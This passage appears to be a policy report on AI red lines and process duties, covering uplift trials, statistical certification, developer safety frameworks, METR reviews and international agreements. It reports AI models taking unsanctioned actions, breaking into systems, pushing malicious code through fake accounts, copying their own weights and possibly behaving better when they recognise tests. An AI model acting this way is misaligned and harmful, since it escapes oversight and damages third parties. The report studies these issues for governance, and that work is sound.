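So few people finished that only a large effect would have been visible, so the result does not show that AI gave no help. A rough 95 percent range for the difference in completion rates runs from nine percentage points lower with AI to six points higher. In relative terms, AI might have cut the success rate to about a fifth of the rate without it, or almost tripled it. These models would easily pass under a ban on models that multiply novices' success by ten, but a regulator could not be sure whether they would pass under a ban on an uplift of more than five percentage points.

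A larger trial would help, but to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent, it would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many novices in total as this one. Researchers would also have to work quickly, because developers have released several generations of models since the mid-2025 ones this trial tested. The trial also can't show what AI does for trained biologists, or for a group with a year to spare. Transformer reports that AISI's internal studies have found novices succeeding at hard laboratory tasks with AI, so the evidence on practical work is mixed.

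Put these results together and the models of 2025 may have crossed a line on helping novices *design* something dangerous without crossing one on helping them *make* it. (The comparison is loose, because the studies used different tasks and a plan for recreating a virus is not a weapon design.)

Anthropic's decisions in the autumn of 2026 also depended on how its thresholds were worded. The company has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September, treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. These thresholds trigger stronger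 safeguards, not a ban. A treaty that made the lower threshold a red line would force Opus 5.5 off the market, while one that used the higher threshold would allow even Mythos 5.2 to stay.

### Proving that something almost never happens

Once negotiators have agreed on a definition, a developer has to show that its model complies with it. Suppose a treaty allows violations in at most one task in 10,000. If every test run has the same probability *p* of a violation, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual cautious estimate of *p* is the value at which this chance is 5 percent, because any higher rate would probably have produced at least one violation.

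Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a violation rate *p* of roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 100 clean runs show only that the rate is probably below 3 percent. Showing that it is probably below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs if one of them contains a violation.

AISI's incident shows how little a short series of tests can prove. All ten runs with unsanctioned action involved Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. After nine clean runs, a model's violation rate could still be as high as 28 percent. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too crude for so few runs.) Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, so these numbers alone don't show that any one of the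 five behaved better than Mythos 5.

At a hypothetical $10 a run, 30,000 runs would cost $300,000, which is trivial for a company that spends $1 billion on training. A rate of one in 10,000 may still be too high, since a model that handles a million tasks a day could cross the red line 100 times a day, but the developer could run more tests to test for a lower rate. The bigger difficulty is that the formula assumes the tests resemble real use.

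That assumption fails if a model can recognise a test. Suppose a model violates the rule in one real task in 1,000, ten times the permitted rate, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95 percent of tests, only 1,500 of the 30,000 runs show its real behaviour. There is about a 22 percent chance that none of those 1,500 runs contains a violation and the developer certifies the model. A model that recognised every test would always pass.

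Researchers disagree about how often models behave better because they know they are being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up work on the AISI incident, but Anthropic and AISI differ on whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being in a test. For models from before mid-2025, Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence tilted slightly against such awareness, but scoring the same studies more generously could reverse the result. Models can also behave worse when they think they are in a simulation, since they may attack a computer that they would leave alone if they knew it was real.

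Users who search for failures cause a different problem. A successful jailbreak might turn up only once in a million random prompts, so 30,000 runs would almost certainly miss it. But once someone who wants to misuse the model finds it and posts it online, it works for everyone who copies it. AISI has found jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request in every system it has tested. For biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, so safeguards can improve a great deal. However, expert time measures effort and can't be converted into a rate of violations per task.

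A run also counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a violation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included a fourth break-in, in January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Few regulators could search on that scale, and a developer less interested in finding problems might have stopped after the first search.

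### Why AI researchers are divided

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about whether a red line would help. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked.

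Probably the best argument against red lines came from a forecaster at a nonprofit, who said that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. "No self-improvement" describes the danger, but nobody can test it. "No score above 90 on this benchmark" is easy to test, but a developer could keep its model at 89, or build a dangerous model that happens to do badly on the benchmark.

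Others worried about enforcement. A researcher at a leading developer expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some thought it would take authoritarian control or an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. One researcher feared that a red line set too early would block useful work and one set too late would be worthless. Another thought that AI might automate AI research without much happening as a result, so a ban would have stopped progress without any benefit. A former employee of a leading developer was more ambivalent, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule makes mistakes, but a company would find it hard to argue its way around one.

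The interviews can't show what AI researchers in general think. The team invited 182 people, and the 25 who took part were not a random sample. Eleven of them worked or had worked at a leading developer, and may have had reasons to dislike limits on that developer. The interviewers also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a major response, which is looser than a prohibition. They asked about self-improvement, which is probably the hardest of the well-known red lines to define, and the same people might have viewed a ban on self-copying more favorably.

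Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best coding and research systems to themselves. A rule against releasing self-improving models would not cover one that a company uses only to build its next model.

### Better definitions and the burden of proof

Supporters of red lines reply that a technical body can refine the definitions. This is fairly persuasive for replication. Such a body could decide that a copy means a working system on a computer that nobody gave the model, that a first instruction does not count as assistance, and that refusals don't matter. That would settle most of the disputes over Opus 4.6. But the body would have to work quickly. Success rates in Air's test rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months of Claude releases, so experts who met once a year could have found the models far below the line at one meeting and far above it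 at the next.

Setting a red line for weapons uplift takes more than expertise. Biologists can estimate how many more novices would succeed in making a biological weapon with a given model, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk to accept in exchange for faster vaccine development. Governments would have to decide that, and they may not agree.

Supporters also want developers to bear the burden of proof, which IDAIS says they could meet with "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Under a five-point limit, that burden would have kept the models in the biology trial off the market. But it doesn't make the evidence any clearer. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can estimate the risk of rare accidents because they can specify in advance how a reactor or an aircraft might fail. This isn't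 possible for AI systems that do almost any task in almost any setting, and researchers have not agreed on how best to model their risks.

Developers can meet the burden of proof most easily when a model is well below the line. If it keeps failing at a step that replication requires, it probably can't replicate, and a few hundred serious attempts to make it succeed would be decent evidence. AISI built RepliBench partly to support this kind of argument. Once a model can do every step, its developer has to argue that it won't replicate, rather than that it can't. The developer then needs the 30,000 runs, and has to worry about determined users and about the model recognising that it is being tested. A line on ability avoids this by banning the model outright, which is simpler to enforce but much more costly if the model is the company's best product.

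### When a model is already over the line

On a plain reading of the Beijing wording, at least one model had crossed the replication line by May 2026. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights to another computer and started the copy without human help. The computers were easy targets, but the wording doesn't require difficult ones. The Beijing scientists had wanted reliable tests in place before there was any meaningful risk of a model crossing a line, and for replication it is now too late for that.

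A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can withdraw Qwen3.6-27B, because its weights are already on other people's computers. If a treaty banned every system with this ability, neither China nor any other country where someone has downloaded the model could comply fully on the day it joined. Negotiators could exempt existing models and ban only new ones. Criminals would still have the old models, but the ban could keep better replicators out of their hands. Negotiators would also find it awkward to explain why new models must not have an ability that a free one already has.

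They could instead move the line, perhaps to replication on well-defended networks. Moving it once would be sensible if the first line was badly placed, but after several moves nobody would believe in the next line. Developers' own frameworks have already moved in this direction. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer holds up releases. Both companies may have had good technical reasons, but they made these changes as models were gaining the ability to replicate, and a model's success on a replication test is no longer enough to delay its release.

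Instead of banning the ability, governments could prohibit people from releasing a self-copying agent, much as they prohibit computer viruses. They would then need ways to find the copies and shut them down. This is a reasonable fallback for models that are already public, but it offers little protection against a system that copies itself without being asked, which was the danger the Beijing scientists had in mind.

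Weapons uplift is different, because governments may still have time to set a red line before models cross it. If Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2 is right, governments could set the line at help with novel weapons. They would have to specify the type of user, the baseline for comparison and the size of the increase before the next generation of models arrives, and pay for trials several times larger than the one with 153 novices.

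## Do process duties change what developers do?

Frontier developers have worked under process duties, most of them voluntary, since 2024. Counting the resulting documents is much easier than telling whether the duties changed what a company did, since it might have tested its models and added safeguards anyway.

### Who published, and when

Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Of the 20 eventual signatories, 12 had done so by about late 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its own devices. The remaining six had published nothing: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI). Some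 of the six may have published frameworks since.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there did not cause them. The commitments probably mattered more to companies that were behind these three. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline, which is the most likely reason for the timing. xAI published a draft that month and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

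Publishing a framework is only one of the Seoul commitments. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, and it released the first safety information about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments, but Google replied that it was honouring them, and nobody had the power to settle the dispute.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, 17 points more than the top scorer. Almost no company quantified the risk it would tolerate or named the capabilities that would make it pause development.

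The standard is demanding. Some of the low marks reflect immature science, because a company can't honestly state a numerical risk that nobody knows how to estimate. This doesn't excuse the missing pause conditions, which a company could write down today if it were willing to follow them.

### What happened to the promises to pause

Anthropic once made the firmest promise, committing in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now promises to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors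 went ahead.

Critics still resent the change. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included it in a list of nine complaints about the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei replied at length and defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

OpenAI added a similar exception when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions have some value, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

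Google DeepMind never made as firm a promise. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company warns that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. All three companies have given much the same reason for retaining discretion, which is that a company that stops alone falls behind while the public still faces the risk from its competitors' models. This is a fair argument for an international minimum standard, which would bind the competitors as well. It also suggests that a company free to rewrite its own threshold will not keep to it for long under pressure.

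Some revisions have strengthened a framework. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, along with safety reviews before some large internal deployments. That April, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracked, saying it would deal with the problem through its rules for users. But the separate framework that OpenAI wrote for California's law and the EU code has a tier for harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU code requires every signatory to assess. A process duty backed by law therefore seems to have led OpenAI to cover again a risk that it had dropped from its voluntary framework.

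### Thresholds that did make a difference

In several cases, a company reached a threshold and then did what it had promised. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would give novices significant help with known biological weapons, so it switched on stricter safeguards. These included classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) and better protection for the model's weights. OpenAI did something similar two months later with ChatGPT agent. Google added precautions to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning for weapons uplift.

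OpenAI also held back an open-weight model for several weeks that summer to test whether someone could retrain it to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It released the model after concluding that even a retrained version stayed below the company's "High" threshold. Testing before release was sensible because OpenAI could not have taken the weights back once they were public.

These cases are the best evidence that frameworks affect conduct, because each company accepted some burden after a test. But the burdens were modest, such as filters that annoy some legitimate users or a delay of a few weeks, and the companies still got to sell the models. None of the three appears to have abandoned a model because of a threshold.

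The details of Anthropic's case are also less flattering than the outline. About a week before it released Opus 4, the company narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's latest risk report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filtering classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. The company then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though it still rated the risk as low. Anyone checking the paperwork during those months would have found a threshold and the matching safeguard, but no sign of the gap. But the public might never have heard about the gap if Anthropic had not committed to publishing risk reports.

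Some of developers' more expensive decisions were not triggered by a threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and Amodei counts the delay among the steps that cost the company most. Yet none of the four threat models in Anthropic's risk reports covers cyberattacks by customers. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, after that summer's break-ins, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

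Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company learned this from public failures. An incident with victims is harder to explain away than a score near a threshold, and companies may respond more readily to embarrassment than to their own frameworks.

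### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Since Anthropic has largely replaced its promise to pause with a promise to report, much depends on whether its reports would reveal a serious problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers its models up to July. One section deals with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument goes roughly like this:

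- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly.
- The misbehaviour that Anthropic knows about causes little expected harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model in every situation, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. It had called the same risk "very low" in its previous report.

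On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training.

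They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing, the model's limited ability, matters as much as the agreement. That protection disappears as models improve, and Anthropic is working hard to improve them. If the argument now depends little on the safeguards and the training, the same report could not support the same conclusion about a much more capable model.

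Two other METR reviews had a similar result. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It accepted the conclusion, but based on evidence that emerged later. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a "no".

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in the unpublished version, where it called a factor of more than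 two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

Outsiders can't check much of what developers do in response to process duties. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern when developers are racing, but withholding the evidence also serves the company's interests.

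The reviews have had some effect on Anthropic's conduct. METR expected the company to revise the February report in response to its criticism. By October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team much the same access to information as employees (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). But METR can't stop a release, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, adding that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

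Gyges is right about authority, but METR's record on independence is better than the criticism implies, because it has repeatedly published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. The real test of that independence will come when METR thinks a risk is high and Anthropic disagrees.

### Laws that hold developers to their own documents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises binding on large frontier developers. A developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a framework or follow the one it has published, makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or fails to report a critical safety incident. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

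In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" for cyber capability. It replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined this capability with long-range autonomy. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, and a company that writes its own rules can benefit from such ambiguity.

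A duty to obey one's own framework also gives companies a reason to promise less. Calvin's list includes the complaint that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with nothing binding on how it uses models internally. Amodei defends this too as flexibility. Whatever the motive, a company can put its ambitious commitments in a voluntary document, where failure would cause some embarrassment, and the promises it can most easily keep in the legal one.

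The incident rule is narrow as well. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts in some circumstances. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it is unclear whether California required a report.

The EU has a heavier penalty. Its code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they are meeting duties in the AI Act. A breach of the Act can cost up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the Californian maximum for a single violation. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and not to proceed above it. Proving a breach could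 be difficult, though, because the code requires "state of the art" risk modelling, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on that standard.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. As of early December, neither it nor California seems to have announced a fine under these rules. That could mean that developers are complying, or that the regulators are still getting started. Nobody yet knows how a court would treat a framework that a company followed exactly but that proved inadequate.

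### Factories that had to write plans

Older industries offer better evidence, because researchers can compare firms that had to plan with firms that did not. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted management-based regulation for toxic chemicals. Factories had to study how they used the chemicals and write a plan for reducing pollution, but they generally did not have to carry it out.

In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear tested whether state planning laws made any difference at manufacturing plants. Bennear followed about 31,000 plants through the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of plants' annual reported releases, and compared the changes in states with and without a planning law. Releases fell by roughly 30 percent more at plants that had to plan. Those plants were also more likely to adopt measures that prevent pollution at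 its source. The effect on releases lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded.

This is a striking result for a duty to write something down. Planning probably made managers notice waste. Once an engineer had found a solvent leak, the company had its own reason to fix it, because it would then buy less solvent. That would also explain why the effect faded, since a factory runs out of cheap fixes.

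The study compared the same plants over time, which removes fixed differences between states, but a state might have passed its law just as its industries were about to become cleaner anyway. The plants also reported their own figures, and only had to report chemicals they used above a certain amount. Bennear later estimated that up to 40 percent of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts might have come from plants dropping below that threshold, so some of the improvement may not have been real.

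A study of workplace safety distinguishes between having a written plan and carrying it out. Since 1991 California has required employers to have a written programme for preventing injuries. John Mendeloff and colleagues at the RAND Corporation evaluated the rule in 2012 and found that inspectors often checked only whether the document existed. In a small share of inspections, they looked further and cited the employer for failing to train workers, correct hazards or investigate accidents. Injury rates at those workplaces fell by more than 20 percent over the next two years. Employers cited only for lacking the document showed no comparable improvement.

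### Where the duties are likely to work

The evidence from the factories suggests that a process duty works best when it uncovers a problem the company would like to fix. AI companies have many such problems. Anthropic did not want to leave a hole in its filters for eleven months, and OpenAI did not want its models to attack Hugging Face. A duty to search for such failures and report them could do a lot of good at little cost, even with a light penalty. But planning doesn't make it cheaper to hold back a profitable model, and the weakened promises to pause suggest that companies resist doing so even after writing it into their own policies.

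The duty also needs someone to check evidence beyond the document itself. California's workplace inspectors got results when they asked whether workers had received training, and METR learned most from material that the public never saw. An inspector of AI developers would need a right to similar access that the company can't withdraw. It would also help if developers made testable claims. Cotra observes that they do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, so an auditor may find little definite enough to audit.

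The effect of a process duty also depends on who can change its text. The EU's list of risks seems to have made OpenAI address a risk that it had dropped from its voluntary framework, because OpenAI could not edit the list. An international minimum standard could set the risks that every framework must cover and require developers to get an outside body's approval before loosening a threshold. Developers could still tighten their own thresholds as quickly as they liked.

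The largest gap is in measurement. Bennear could detect the effect of planning because thousands of plants reported their releases in pounds every year. No similar study of AI is possible, because there are at most a few dozen frontier developers and the catastrophes that a minimum standard is meant to prevent have not happened. Standardized incident reports would be the nearest substitute. They would have to start soon to be of much use, because researchers need to compare incident rates before and after a duty takes effect.

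## What governments have agreed to so far

Governments have accepted more than a dozen international texts on AI since 2021. Only one is a treaty, and none forbids a frontier developer from training or releasing a model with a named capability. The table lists the main texts by date, along with the UN votes most relevant to red lines.

| Text | Date | States | United States and China | Content | Legal force |
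|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | 193 | China; the US was not a member | Use red lines, impact assessments | Not binding |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Both | General support for testing and transparency | Not binding |
| General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | Both | Mostly process, in general terms | Not binding |
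| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 and the EU | US only | Process duties, a promise to set capability thresholds | Not binding |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | September 2024 | More than a dozen and the EU | US only | Process duties; each state decides whether to ban a use | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it |
| US–China understanding on nuclear weapons decisions | November 2024 | 2 | Both | Use red line | Not binding |
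| General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons | December 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | US against, China abstaining | Talks towards a use red line | Not binding |
| General Assembly vote on AI in nuclear command | December 2025 | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | US against | Use red line | Not binding |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | 88, counting international organisations | Both | Access to AI, voluntary safety work | Not binding |
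| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | Open to both | Discussion | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | 20 and the European Commission | Neither | Process duties, thresholds that trigger a meeting | Not binding |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | 9, plus 9 companies | Neither | Process duties | Not binding |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons | 21 November 2026 | Parties to a UN weapons convention, by consensus | Both | Talks on rules for a use | Undecided |
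| Bridgetown Call | 23 November 2026 | No count reported | Not reported | Investment in AI capacity | Not binding |

### Red lines for surveillance and weapons

No text that names a prohibition has more support than UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 members adopted. It states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". It also recommends that governments introduce ethical impact assessments, a process duty. The United States had left UNESCO in 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and has announced that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

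Agreeing committed UNESCO's members to little, because UNESCO can't inspect anyone and each government decides for itself what counts as "mass" surveillance. China, which runs one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras, accepted the same text as the other members.

The understanding on nuclear weapons is narrower and clearer. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. A year later the UN General Assembly passed a resolution asking nuclear-armed states to keep human control over command systems that use AI, and the United States and Russia were among the nine countries that voted against it. Donald Trump had replaced Biden by then, but he has since reportedly agreed with Xi that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. The United States therefore probably objected more to the resolution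 or the forum than to the principle.

The longest attempt to set a red line for AI concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on these weapons. In 2024 the United States had voted for a similar text and Israel had abstained, a shift the paper attributes partly to the new American administration. Support among other states has changed little. The Assembly recorded 166 votes in favour in 2024 and 164 in 2025, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports a similar number in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

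The resolution those 164 states voted for urges the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, to finish a list of elements for a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations". It does not ban any weapons. Most states favour a two-tier structure for the agreement. The upper tier would prohibit weapons that nobody can use in compliance with the laws of war, and the lower tier would limit the rest. Using the upper-tier weapons is already illegal, so much of what the agreement would add is in the lower tier.

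Governments have also spent years debating how to describe autonomous weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description, while most others feared that this would exempt weapons built to injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target, because a broader description might include ordinary guided missiles. Most other states thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues see these as disputes about which weapons each government wants to exempt.

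The parties to the convention met again in November 2026. Russia was still holding up the talks the day before they ended, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). On 21 November the parties agreed to start developing rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to draw up a text and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The Associated Press headlined its report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), which is also a fair description. The best-supported campaign for an AI red line has reached the drafting stage after 13 years of discussion.

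This is discouraging for anyone who wants a quick agreement on dangerous capabilities. Inspectors can at least look at an autonomous weapon, and negotiators can draw on a century of law on armed conflict. A red line on autonomous replication has neither advantage and is harder to define. But it might be easier to negotiate, because armies want autonomous weapons, while hardly any government wants a model that copies itself without permission.

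### The capabilities that governments named in Seoul

The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024 is the closest governments have come to a capability red line. It names two abilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example through deception or through replication without explicit human approval. These resemble the lines scientists drew in Beijing two months earlier. The United States, India, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria were among those that accepted the wording. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

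The ministers did not prohibit either ability. They described a capability as a severe risk only if it lacked adequate mitigation, so a developer with good safeguards could continue. The Paris summit of February 2025, their deadline for setting thresholds, ended without any. Two and a half years after naming these dangerous abilities, the twenty-seven governments still have not agreed on thresholds for them. Some may have lost interest once the later summits turned to investment. Others probably found that the tests were not yet good enough to justify specific thresholds.

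### The Call for Control

The Call for Control of September 2026 is one of the two texts that come closest to a minimum standard for frontier developers. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, heads the list of signatories.

Reports differ on how many countries signed. The list that the President of Finland published on 21 September has 22 names, of which two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. The other 19 each come from a different country, so the list covers 20 countries and the Commission. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) gives the same figure. Stanciuc, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), counted 21 countries a day later, probably by subtracting the Commission from the 22 names, which counts Finland twice. The statement stayed open for other leaders to endorse, so the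 total may have risen since.

The Call makes three requests, each less firm than the one before. It asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and access for qualified evaluators, and it asks governments for common standards and shared incident reports. It asks UN members only to consider an institution that could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first request is odd because only a government can make testing mandatory, although a company can promise to test its own models. The leaders who signed the Call could have promised to pass laws requiring testing in their own countries, but the Call contains no such promise.

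Under the third request, the immediate consequence of a model crossing a threshold is a meeting of governments. Under a red line, the model may not go on sale, and under the Seoul commitments, the developer has to add safeguards. If a test showed that a new model could break into well-defended networks without help, for example, the institution would invite governments to discuss it, and the model could stay on sale while they talked. This is weak, but it might be useful as an alarm, because no international body currently has the job of calling governments together when a model reaches a dangerous level. A government could also accept it without agreeing in advance to any ban. The Call doesn't specify who would set the thresholds or decide that a model had crossed one.

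The signatories' own laws fall well short of what the Call requests. Schwab and colleagues' study of national rules covers six of the signatories outside the EU, namely Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. At the end of July, two months before the Call, none of the six legally required model developers to test anything. Canada, South Africa and the Emirates had no duty of any kind to report serious AI incidents. Acting on the Call would change these countries' laws a great deal, so the Call has more potential depth than most of the texts in the table, but it sets no deadline for action.

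Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the major AI powers that stayed out. Three of the six signed the next text.

### The Paris Declaration

The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026, alongside nine companies. France's presidency published it under a different name, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Five of the nine countries had already signed the Call for Control. In total, 24 countries (about one in eight UN members) and the Commission back at least one of the two texts.

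The companies that signed include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as Mistral AI and Cohere, whose models Schwab and colleagues place below the frontier based on estimates of their training compute. The others are Domyn, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and Synthesia, which makes video avatars. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, although all three had made the Seoul commitments, and neither did any Chinese developer. The American government did not sign, but several of the most important American companies did. A minimum standard that relied on companies' signatures could cover those companies without the American government's participation, but only for as long as they chose to remain signatories.

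Nearly everything in the declaration is a process commitment, and the verbs show how firm each one is. The text that the Government of the Netherlands published has the signatories "commit", "agree", "recognize" or "acknowledge", roughly in descending order of strength:

- Developers *commit* to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- Developers *commit* to build mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use.
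- Governments *commit* to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.
- The signatories *agree* to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.
- Governments *recognize* the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.
- The signatories *recognize* the value of sharing information on serious incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".
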